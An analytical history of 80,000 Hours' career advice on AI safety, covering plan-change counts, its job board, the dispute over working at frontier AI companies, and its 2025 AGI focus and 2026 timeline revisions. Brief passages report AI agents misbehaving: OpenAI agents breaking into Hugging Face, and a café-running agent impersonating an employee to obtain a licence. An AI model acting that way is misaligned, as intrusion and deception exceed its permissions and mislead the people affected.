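Individual cases show how hard it is to count the careers that the advice changed. The 80,000 Hours review of 2018 describes Cullen, a Harvard law student who was already interested in effective altruism and planned either to work in corporate law and donate or to work in environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser, Peter McIntyre, suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to people in the field. This led to an internship and a job offer at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, and Cullen then planned to join OpenAI as a policy researcher. Both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought this path would have been quite unlikely without the advice.

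Michael Page's career followed the changes in 80,000 Hours' advice. He learned about effective altruism from news coverage of earning to give, and donated money while working as a lawyer. After reading 80,000 Hours' argument that good projects were short of people, he left the law to help restructure the Centre for Effective Altruism. He later advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and joined CSET, an AI policy think tank. Page estimated that he moved into direct work two years earlier because of 80,000 Hours.

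Cassidy had been a doctor for four years when she searched online for ways to have more impact and found the organisation's profile of medicine. She moved into public health, then into research on biological risks at Oxford. Of the three stories, hers is the best evidence that the advice redirected someone, because she came to it from outside the movement. Cullen might well have heard of AI policy from other effective altruists within a year or two even without the advice.

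All three accounts predate the stricter standard. Estimates of the advice's effect depend heavily on whether it redirected careers or only sped them up. In 2017 the staff calculated that they had influenced 96,000 years of work if each of their 3,200 plan changes affected the remaining 30 years of a career, but only 6,400 years if they had brought each change forward by two years, as Page thought they had in his case.

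Credit is also hard to divide when several groups help the same person. The notes to the 2018 review give the example of Sally, who changes career after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both, each group can truthfully claim that the change would not have happened without it, and adding their claims together counts her twice. If either would have been enough, neither can make that claim. People who went into AI safety often had a local group, a book and a few friends in the field as well as 80,000 Hours, so both situations must be common. The staff admitted that they knew of no better way to divide the credit.

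Public interest in AI, which ChatGPT spread at the end of 2022, is another possible explanation after that year, but it doesn't account for all the growth in 80,000 Hours' own figures. Applications for advising rose from 909 in 2020 to 2,193 in 2021 and 5,663 in 2022, then more slowly to 9,444 in 2024. Most of the proportional growth came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Advertising is a likelier cause of the jump in 2022, when the marketing budget rose from about $120,000 to $2.65 million. The advertisements attracted attention more easily than they changed careers. In 2025 an internal analysis found that they weren't attracting promising users as cheaply as staff had hoped, and staff cut the spending.

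In 2017, when the field had fewer than 100 people, more than 15 others were training to join it because of 80,000 Hours. Even if Cotra's correction halves that number, it was a considerable part of the next generation. The field is now far larger, and since 2024 the organisation has learned of a few hundred placements, not all of them in AI. If the field has several thousand people, 80,000 Hours found jobs for only a small minority of the newcomers, although many of the others may have read its articles. De Santis reports that about half the people hired for the jobs its headhunters were trying to fill had never been in its database of over 16,000 candidates.

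80,000 Hours probably had the most effect on who went into AI safety before 2022, when the field was tiny and few others were recommending it. It could measure its current effect better by randomly choosing which borderline applicants to advise, then comparing the careers of the two groups some years later. It turns away far more people than it advises, so it could do this without advising fewer people.

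### Looking for a job in the field

People who took the advice often found few jobs to apply for. In 2018 the staff noticed that members of the movement were concentrating on jobs at effective altruist organisations, which had far too few openings, and published an article to point this out. The article didn't help enough, and in 2019 applicants complained on the EA Forum about how many people were competing for each job. 80,000 Hours accepted that its communication was partly to blame, and that it should have said much more often that there were valuable jobs elsewhere.

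The phrase "talent gaps" had caused part of the confusion. 80,000 Hours had used it for its 2015 argument about people and money, and readers naturally took it to mean that a talented graduate would find work easily. Its surveys of employers strengthened that impression. In 2017, employers said they would pay an average of $1.2 million for three more years of a junior employee's time and $3.6 million for a senior employee's.

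The staff later conceded that these numbers deserved less trust. They had given too little thought to the time senior people spend hiring and managing recruits, which can offset much of what a recruit contributes. An employer might also pay a great deal to keep one excellent researcher and still reject a hundred capable applicants, because it lacks the managers to train them or needs a skill they don't have. 80,000 Hours proposed dropping the general phrase and naming the particular skills that were scarce.

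Requirements could also rise after people had committed to a career path. Early in 2018, some leading figures in AI safety told the staff that a future researcher should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. The organisation's published advice settled on the top ten. Some people it had advised in 2017 were therefore following a recommendation it might no longer have made. The staff were too unsure of the new standard to tell them to stop, and took some comfort in the fact that the same training was useful for AI policy, engineering and earning to give.

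80,000 Hours responded to the shortage of posts by listing many more, mostly outside effective altruist organisations. Its job board carried 1,820 vacancies in 2020 and 5,498 in 2024. Clicks grew faster than vacancies, from about 80 per vacancy in 2020 to 175 in 2024, on the organisation's figures. Clicks are not applications, and the board also covers problems other than AI, but the trend is unlikely to be good for applicants. In the staff's survey for the half-year update, employers also reported more weak candidates from the board than in 2024, though it still supplied about a fifth of the top candidates at the 45 employers that gave usable answers.

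Personal advice has become harder to get. The staff gave one call for roughly every three applications in 2020 and one for every seven in 2024, and they have since raised the bar again. They have also begun contacting talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety to offer them calls.

Employers are also asking for help finding people. De Santis reports that in one quarter of 2026 the headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations working on advanced AI, and hiring managers contacted about three times as many of its candidates as usual. A year earlier, software had cut the staff time for a search from several hours to as little as five minutes, so the team's work was limited by the number of worthwhile jobs. The team has helped place about 40 people since the start of 2025, or about one in 400 of those in its database, though many of the rest probably aren't looking for a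 new job.

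## The dispute over sending people to AI companies

After 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first, it had to advise people on where to work on it, and many of the best-known safety jobs were at the companies building the most advanced systems. In the 2017 profile, Wiblin wrote that researchers in the field mostly worked in academia and at technology companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. His example of a successful career was Paul Christiano, who moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, did independent research and then received a job offer from OpenAI.

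OpenAI was then a nonprofit with little to sell. It and its rivals now compete to release more capable models, and safety research helps them compete because customers want systems that follow instructions. A reader who joins one of these companies to make AI safer may also hasten the danger they fear.

### The OpenAI vacancies

80,000 Hours first gave detailed advice on working at leading AI labs in June 2023. It called such a job an important option whose effects were complex to assess, and warned that readers should probably avoid some roles. As of May 2024, its *Should you work at a leading AI company?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages. 80,000 Hours staff also saw a case for jobs unrelated to safety. Hilton wrote in February 2024 that such a job could be the best career step for some readers, and that this was the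 core reason the job board listed them.

By then OpenAI was giving its supporters reasons to doubt it. In autumn 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, but he regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. In spring 2024 several senior members of the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems, resigned and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it. It then dissolved the team. Until May 2024 it also used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed.

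In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (3 July 2024) asked 80,000 Hours and similar groups to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies. Raemon thought OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless, and had done so little serious safety work, that the movement should stop going out of its way to give it free resources, but accepted that some individuals might be right to work there. Raemon would also have dropped Anthropic's jobs, but thought the case was less clear.

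The head of the job board agreed with much of this, including the charge of manipulativeness, and had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But the head said the board existed to help people find jobs where they could work on an important problem or gain experience for doing so, and that listing a job did not endorse the employer. News stories about the resignations and secret agreements had already led the board to tighten its OpenAI listings about a month earlier. It now carried only information security and direct safety jobs, having dropped those with a looser connection to safety. The board did not grant Raemon's main request.

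Several commenters thought readers would miss the distinction between listing a job and endorsing it. One, who organised AI safety groups, threatened to stop recommending 80,000 Hours until the job board carried warning labels. Another critic had complained to staff that the board listed lobbying and engineering support jobs at AI companies under the heading of AI safety. The critics had a point, since 80,000 Hours knew from its talent-gap surveys and ranked lists how readily readers take its pages as advice. One commenter disagreed, arguing that OpenAI would fill the posts anyway and that it was better for a safety-conscious person to have them. This argument depends on whether safety-conscious people could get anything done at OpenAI, and several had just resigned because they thought they couldn't.

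### The advice since August 2024

Koehler (2024) announced a rewrite on 30 August. Staff had decided on it in May because the events of the previous year had made them more concerned, and because they wanted to explain why some people should still take these jobs. The new version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), gives the recommendation "it's complicated". It says "some" roles have a high potential for reducing risk, where the earlier version said "many roles" did. It no longer lists the chance to shape the company as an advantage, and it says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

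| Work at a frontier AI company | Advice from 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research and engineering | Among the best jobs for the right person |
| Information security, such as preventing the theft of a model | Same, and probably useful even at an irresponsible company |
| Designing and running procedures for releasing models safely | Same |
| Governance research and advocacy | Some roles, though companies have an interest in shaping their own regulation |
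| Making models more capable | Avoid, unless the reader trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them |
| Product, sales, marketing, communications, fundraising and most operations | Same |

The last two rows cover the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, so 80,000 Hours advises against most of those jobs. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely. It calls this rule "pretty reasonable" and lists several exceptions.

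Some safety research also speeds up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also much more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does. It also takes seriously the idea that delay can be dangerous, because if the world's stock of computer chips keeps growing while AI research pauses, progress may be more sudden when it resumes.

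Another exception has become less reliable. 80,000 Hours suggests that building ever larger models contributes most to the race, and that work done after this first stage of training contributes less. Since late 2024, however, AI companies have got many of their biggest gains from reinforcement learning at the later stage. A reader who chose a job because of that distinction could now be doing the work that the rule warns against.

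80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that somebody else would take the job anyway, although MacAskill once used it to defend a job in petrochemicals. A company that offers someone a job probably thinks they will do it better than the runner-up, which is worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more applicant means more work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if somebody else would do it otherwise.

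80,000 Hours is less sure about people who want to work on capabilities for a few years to build skills and then move to safety. Before its 2023 review, it asked a group of experts the general question, and 80k After Hours broadcast 11 of their anonymous answers. One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The respondent argued that one more person would add only 1/6,000 to that effort and might gain enough skill and standing to become a leader in safety.

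The fraction is tiny, but so is the share of AI risk that one safety researcher can remove, which 80,000 Hours doesn't dismiss. If progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, one more person working on capabilities shortens the time left by 1/6,000, and everyone in AI safety loses that much time. With the 300 safety workers that Hilton counted in 2022, the safety field would lose 300/6,000 of a person-year, or about two and a half weeks, for each year that person worked on capabilities. Someone who came out even slightly better at safety research would soon make that up.

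But most conference authors have nothing to do with the largest models. If 1,000 people were advancing those models and 1,000 were doing technical safety work, each year one person spent on capabilities would take away a year of one person's safety research. The respondent's argument was therefore much better when the safety field was small. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use the same reasoning to justify almost anything, though it doesn't claim the reasoning is always wrong. It advises people to look hard for another way to gain the experience.

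80,000 Hours advises readers who take a job at one of these companies to keep friends outside it, so that they don't end up talking only to people whose incomes depend on its success. It also advises them to save enough to be able to quit, because pay often rewards staying, and to notice if their role changes, since some companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other ones. It recommends judging a company by actions that require sacrifice, because the staff who praise its mission are mostly people who believed in it enough to join.

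In 2025, 80,000 Hours included the warning in its strategy. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives working at an AI company as its example of a role where someone can accidentally do a lot of harm.

### The case for joining

Safety researchers need models to study, and a few companies own the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours points out that insiders get stronger models, more computing power, better information and more experienced collaborators. People who write safety procedures can talk to the engineers who must follow them. A careful company can also set an example for others. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks within about a year.

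*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest defence of joining an AI company by someone who has done so. Joe Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave.

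Carlsmith first raised an objection to his own job, that the gravest danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help. He gave the objection some weight but thought the work was worth trying. A system could cause a disaster by following a badly drafted instruction, much as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he asked for. Much of the danger may also come from cases between plain obedience and plain disobedience. What the document permits will also matter if powerful people try to misuse the system. And after years of writing about alignment from a distance, he wanted to see what putting a plan into practice was like.

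His defence is persuasive partly because he concedes so much. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might be the cause. He believes nobody has an adequate plan. The best one he could think of was to get lucky or to have less advanced AIs solve the problem while their developers struggle to check the results. He wrote that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence yet.

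None of this settles what one person should do in the actual world. Carlsmith argues that a person's work can do good even at an employer that does harm overall, and says he knows people at worse institutions than Anthropic who he thinks are right to stay. But he says employees should expect by default to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, and that anyone claiming to be an exception needs good reasons. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He notes that this test is flawed because, without Anthropic, all of its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better.

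Carlsmith agrees with much of what the critics want on capability restraint, his term for slowing or halting development. But he argues that a pause only gives people time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. Companies can also help bring about a pause by publishing evidence that their own systems are dangerous.

The weakest part of the case is influence over big decisions. Carlsmith himself is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. Holding back a model or leaving the race would have that kind of cost, and he thinks Anthropic may eventually reach a point where it should leave. One reader asked whether investors wouldn't replace the chief executive if it tried to leave. The reader understood that, as of November 2024, a trust controlled three of Anthropic's five board seats, but that a large enough majority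 of voting shareholders could change the trust's powers.

Another commenter wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that Carlsmith lobby for an international treaty instead. Lobbying is a fair alternative for a well-known philosopher who writes clearly, but it is less obviously open to an engineer whose skill is running experiments on large models.

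### The case for leaving

The argument reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His resignation post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Booth (2026) interviewed him for Time in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* about his fear that the AI race was putting humanity at risk. Coxon's resignation is little evidence against 80,000 Hours, which would have advised him not to take that kind of job.

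Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team, the kind of place 80,000 Hours recommends, for METR, an independent evaluator that 80,000 Hours lists among the alternatives. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. That summer hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benton thought it was partly luck that nothing as severe had happened at Anthropic.

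On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than anyone else. But he argued that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because the companies' main goal is to ship the next model and safety sometimes gets in the way. He rejected the claims that America must beat China and that one company must win because the others would behave worse. In his view none of them is ready to build frontier systems safely.

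Bengio also described how attachment to one's work can distort judgement. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and he changed his mind only when ChatGPT appeared. He quoted Coxon as saying that people inside the companies accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part as safely as they can. Bengio's testimony is important, but he was a university professor when he played down the warnings. Leaving a company would remove the salary and the shares, but people can become attached to a line of research anywhere.

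Safety staff may also help a company by their presence. A respected safety team reassures customers and governments, and makes other cautious recruits more comfortable about joining. Advice that weighs jobs one at a time tends to miss this effect, because each recruit adds very little to it. Carlsmith recognised the problem and published his doubts partly so that nobody would mistake his move for an endorsement. He also admitted that Anthropic was already absorbing a worrying share of the field's talent, and wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on that point.

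It is harder to show that leaving AI companies slows AI development. When OpenAI's safety staff resigned in 2024, the company closed their team and carried on. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which became another competitor. Bengio wants people to join LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that cannot scheme against its users. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. In April 2026, 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* and advertised LawZero's vacancies alongside the episode. The episode description also reported his critics' doubt that LawZero can catch up in time with companies that spend so much more.

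Some people oppose these jobs without exception. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, answers "No" to anyone who asks about working at a frontier lab. It argues that the labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines and that none is on track to make them safe. 80,000 Hours would give most software engineers nearly the same answer, and it disagrees with the post mainly about the small share of jobs in safety and security.

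In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (AI Frontiers, 19 November 2026), Connor Williams shifts the question from individuals to the whole movement. Williams criticises effective altruism for its close ties to AI companies and for being too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead.

The first charge has some force against 80,000 Hours. Its advice on AI companies refers readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what those companies can do to reduce risk. A footnote discloses that Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Carlsmith also left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic. These ties don't make the advice wrong. 80,000 Hours openly states its reasons for preferring Anthropic to Meta, and cites an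 outside scorecard, AI Lab Watch, that also ranked Anthropic first. But Anthropic is also the company with the closest links to the movement, so a second opinion from someone without those links would be useful.

The second charge fits 80,000 Hours less well. The organization lists loss of control over AI as a core problem and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to machines, as an emerging one. Its list of careers includes AI safety advocacy, the sort of work that people who want to stop the industry would need.

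### How 80,000 Hours has responded

80,000 Hours does not appear to have replied publicly to Bengio or Williams. At the start of September 2026, days before Coxon resigned, it still listed August 2024 as the date of the last substantial update to its advice on AI companies. Staff had made small changes since then, such as using Coefficient Giving's new name.

80,000 Hours already concedes many of the critics' points in its advice. It warns that colleagues and money can change a person's beliefs and that most jobs at AI companies speed up AI, and it lists alternatives in government, universities and nonprofits. It doesn't address how a good safety team reassures people about a company that is otherwise behaving badly.

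Parts of it are also out of date, as staff warned might happen quickly. The list of concerns about OpenAI covers the boardroom fight, the company's legal structure and the resignations, but not the Hugging Face attack. 80,000 Hours tells readers there that companies might build very powerful general AI in "the next few decades", while its 2025 strategy assumes that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade. The shorter estimate changes the advice. Someone who takes a job mainly for the experience would have less time to use it, and speeding up AI would do more damage because there would be less time for safety work. Access to today's best models also becomes more urgent, which favours joining. Staff would need to weigh these effects, and they have already made much harder estimates for the ranking.

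### Evidence that would help

The most useful evidence would be a record of costly decisions, including both those in which safety staff got their way and those in which they lost. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal safety tests, which is one of the clearest cases so far for having careful people inside AI companies. But its superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power it was promised, which is evidence against. Outsiders hear of only a few such decisions, usually after a resignation or a leak, so companies could resolve much of the dispute by publishing their safety teams' recommendations and what managers did about them.

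It also matters whether companies keep their promises when doing so becomes difficult. Critics say Anthropic weakened its scaling policy, for example by exempting employees with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from one of its security requirements. Carlsmith had not examined the complaint in detail and thought the change might have been reasonable, but he took it as a sign of how little people can rely on voluntary policies as competition grows.

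80,000 Hours could gather evidence on whether employers change people. It knows many of those who found company jobs through its job board and headhunters. It could ask them, before they start and again every two years, how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they actually work on, and what would make them leave. It could also ask people who went to METR or a government institute the same questions. The groups would differ from the start, so changes within each group would be better evidence than differences between them. Asking people whether money affects them is much less useful. In one discussion of Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee said they hadn't noticed any such effect when arguing for commercially costly measures, and another reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them.

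The argument that safety researchers should join AI companies to get access is the easiest to test. They have less reason to join if outsiders can do the same work when companies let them in. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack from outside OpenAI, and Benton chose to work at METR, expecting to do more there than on Anthropic's own safety team.

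## The focus on AGI, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, less than seven months after rewriting its advice on AI companies, 80,000 Hours decided to put nearly all of its new work into advanced AI. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), announced the decision on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, a post on the EA Forum. AI had topped the ranking for almost nine years, so the order of problems did not change, but the decision changed how staff spent their time and what newcomers would find on the website.

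### The reasons and the plan

80,000 Hours (2025) gave three reasons for focusing on AGI. Staff thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people who acted soon could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours thought it could help more people do so in time. The last two reasons are much weaker if AGI is decades away, so the case depended mainly on the forecast.

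To support the forecast, the staff cited Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, along with research on the limits to AI's growth and the views of people inside AI companies. A commenter called David objected that the Metaculus question uses the wrong test. A system can pass by doing well on certain benchmarks, imitating a human and assembling a complicated model car, but it might still be unable to work on one project for weeks or learn a new job as fast as a person. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said the staff had cited it to show how far opinion had moved. The Metaculus date had moved from about 2057 to 2030 in three years. A forecast that changes so much so quickly could move a long way back, which is a risk for an organisation that plans around it.

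Internally, the staff used a definition from Google DeepMind, under which an AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

To make room for the new work, the staff would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, put less effort into building the effective altruism movement, and probably publish no new articles on other subjects for the foreseeable future. They chose work by how much it would help AI go well, so an article on engineered pandemics could still qualify, because AI may make pandemics easier to cause.

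Bowerman later set out tentative plans for each programme.

| Programme | Before | Plan from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Articles on many problems | New articles only on AI and related risks; old ones stay online but less prominently |
| Podcast | 12 of 38 main episodes in 2024 about AI | About 80% of episodes about AI |
| Job board | Staff looked for jobs across several problems | Higher bar for jobs unrelated to AI; more automatic selection in global health, climate change and animal welfare |
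| Advising | Already favoured people interested in AI | Little change, but a higher bar for everyone else |
| Headhunting | Already focused on AI | No change |
| Video | New programme | Mostly topics that help AGI go well |

The advisers and headhunters had favoured AI for years, so their work hardly changed. The website and podcast, where newcomers usually start, changed a lot and drew most of the objections.

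The staff made one large exception and went ahead with publishing the general career guide as a book, because the text was nearly ready, they had a publisher, and they thought it would bring in readers who might later work on AI.

### The loss of a broad entry point

Zach, a commenter who worked on AI full-time, was disappointed and thought that the central organisations of effective altruism should diversify across causes. Zach cited a survey in which about 30% of members said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. If an AI-centred website lost 30% of its readers for the same reason, it would have to persuade a 43% larger share of the rest to send as many people into AI as before (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). That is possible, since the remaining readers would be more interested in AI, but it would be hard. The survey asked about the movement, not 80,000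 Hours, so the loss could be smaller.

Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, gave a personal example. Romain found effective altruism while looking for general advice on doing good, and would have skipped a website about AI careers. The broader ideas led Romain to existential risk, and the largest share of Romain's donations the year before went to AI. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a narrower website could lose support even for work on AI.

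The announcement affected university groups that sent students to 80,000 Hours for advice. Noah, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said the group there asked students to apply for this advice at the end of its introductory course. The organisers had been uneasy about this for some time because they knew how much the advisers favoured AI, and now they would probably stop asking students to apply. One commenter said it would feel like a bait and switch to send students to an adviser who would always steer them towards AI. Another thought the announcement was an improvement because students could now make an informed choice. 80,000 Hours suggested that groups offer a list of several advice services and keep using the career guide.

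Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, acknowledged that the new focus was "definitely a hit" to the number of people finding effective altruism, but thought it was worth it. Koehler agreed that the audience might shrink, though the staff hoped to reach others, such as older people whom the earlier message had not attracted but who might respond to urgency. Bowerman wrote that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism.

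A critic called Nick replied that, whatever its purpose, 80,000 Hours was one of the main ways people joined the movement. Surveys support this, since 59% of members in 2024 said it had been important in getting them involved. The 2024 survey came before the change, so it can't show how many newcomers the movement has lost since.

### Whether to start a separate organisation

Several critics wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name. One of them, Rocky, argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace thirteen years of refinement, search rankings and trust. Rocky also doubted that the change was right even if AGI was five years away, because specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics would then need to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecast.

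Staff had considered a second website and did not rule one out. But a new site would need time to find an audience, and they felt that the existing one did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. Koehler leaned weakly towards changing the existing site.

One commenter summarised the critics' case as being that the movement needs at least one organisation that gives career advice across problems, and that 80,000 Hours should fill this role because it is the obvious candidate. Another commenter argued that the same reasoning works for AI, because the movement also needs a very good AI careers service immediately and only 80,000 Hours has the experienced staff to provide it.

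The choice therefore depends on which gap other people could fill sooner. Probably Good, the careers service that the Nevo brothers founded, already covered much of general careers advice, while nobody else had a team of similar size for AI careers. If AGI is near, this favours the decision to focus on it, because a new AI careers service might take years to build. If AGI is far away, there is time to build one, and 80,000 Hours' trusted general brand is harder to replace.

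### Reputation, consultation and a way back

Håkon asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI plateaued at abilities that were impressive but did not transform the world. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer, but said slow progress would be better for the world and wanted staff to say what they believed in the meantime. Another commenter wondered why people mentioned only the credibility the organisation would lose by being wrong, and not what it would gain by correctly identifying the biggest problem early. AI has not stalled since then, so the damage Håkon feared has not happened.

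The complaints about how the organisation made the announcement are harder to answer. Nick found the post insensitive to people working in global health and animal welfare, because it didn't mention how they might feel. Bowerman apologised. Koehler, who had reviewed the draft for clarity, wished the post had included more of the thinking about the downsides.

One young member complained that 80,000 Hours had neither consulted the community nor warned anyone, and said that a few months' notice would have let other careers services prepare. Another member replied that the movement's institutions had long favoured AI, and that it was better for them to admit it. Messinger wrote that people at 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. By that account the decision was not rushed, but 80,000 Hours also had time to give notice.

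One member also asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would return to its broader work under set conditions, such as investment in AI falling below a stated sum or models failing to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation had said only that it would have a reasonably high threshold for changing its approach, that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, and that it would revisit its priorities after 2025. It does not appear to have published a list of such signs.

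This request was reasonable and would have been easy to grant. Less than a year later, the staff lengthened their forecast but kept the strategy. They may well have been right, because AGI in 2033 would still be soon. But because they stated no condition for changing course, outsiders cannot tell how long the forecast would have to become before they did so.

### Whether AGI can go well at all

Other critics thought the new strategy was too mild. Geoffrey Miller objected to the phrase "helping the transition to AGI go well" because it implies that AGI can be built safely. Miller had seen no good argument that people could solve the technical problem, agree on treaties and enforce them in time. Miller wanted 80,000 Hours to call for an end to attempts to build AGI.

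Koehler replied that a pause would help if everybody observed it, and that the new strategy included working out how to achieve one. But Koehler was less pessimistic about AGI and thought that trying to stop the whole world from developing such a lucrative technology would be a bad strategy. Bowerman also doubted that an effective pause was achievable. Greg Colbourn, who wanted a treaty, replied that a pause might be unlikely but was still more achievable than AGI without a catastrophe, and that nobody had properly justified the belief that things would turn out fine by default.

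Someone concerned about animals raised the opposite fear, that people might keep control of AI and use it badly. If humans still want to eat meat, a richer civilisation spread over more planets could farm hundreds of trillions of animals. A staff member answered that making AGI go well included preventing harmful values from becoming permanent, and a podcast host confirmed that the organisation's definition of impact would still include animals. The answer fits the strategy as written, but it is less reassuring because 80,000 Hours had just stopped writing new articles about farmed animals.

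### The forecast since January 2026

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" in its strategy to "within the next decade". Staff still considered AGI by 2030 plausible but thought it more likely between 2030 and 2035, and gave neither period more than a 50% chance. Those views are consistent with a 20% chance by 2030, 30% in the next five years and 50% later or never, but also with 40%, 45% and 15%.

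The staff lengthened their forecast just as many observers were shortening theirs. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode that he recorded in July, says that early in the year he published what may be the worst-timed thing of his career, an explanation of why experts expected AGI later than before. By then AI agents had improved so much that programmers were leaving them to finish large projects alone. Wiblin brought his own forecast forward by about a year. His estimates for when AI might fully automate AI research moved like this:

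| Wiblin's view | In January 2026 | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be shocked if it happened in | 2027 | 2026 |
| Imaginable in | 2028 | 2027 |
| Plausible in | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

He changed his view because useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, AI companies' revenue had grown rapidly, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research. He also withdrew his January argument that much recent progress came from using more computing power on each question, which would eventually make models more expensive than people. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had since found that the cost of an AI completing a task stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human doing it, even as the tasks got bigger.

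But he still saw a very real chance that the transition would take until the mid-2030s. His main evidence was that AI remained poor at messy work, which has no quick test of success. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and completed the Swedish paperwork, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook and twice impersonated an employee to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A San Francisco shop run by another agent lost $30,000 in about three months. Wiblin noted that most new cafés fail under human managers too, and that a café running at all was a partial success.

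He gave four reasons AGI might take longer. Nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. Current training methods may leave out something essential, such as original insight. Companies train models heavily on coding, where a computer can check the answer, and it is unclear how far that training improves the models' judgement elsewhere. Even fully automated research might not go much faster if it has to wait for computer chips.

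One of these doubts has since weakened. In July Wiblin gave little weight to an original mathematical result by an OpenAI model, and said that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once predicted had not arrived. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd (2026) admitted in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve one until about 2054.

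In March 2025, the month of the new strategy, Todd published an article for 80,000 Hours arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. After checking his own record, he now thinks he underestimated the rate of progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% by the end of 2025.

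He traced the errors partly to arithmetic. Progress on such tests tends to be steady on a logarithmic scale, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had also thought the fast pace after 2024 might slow to the older trend, but it didn't.

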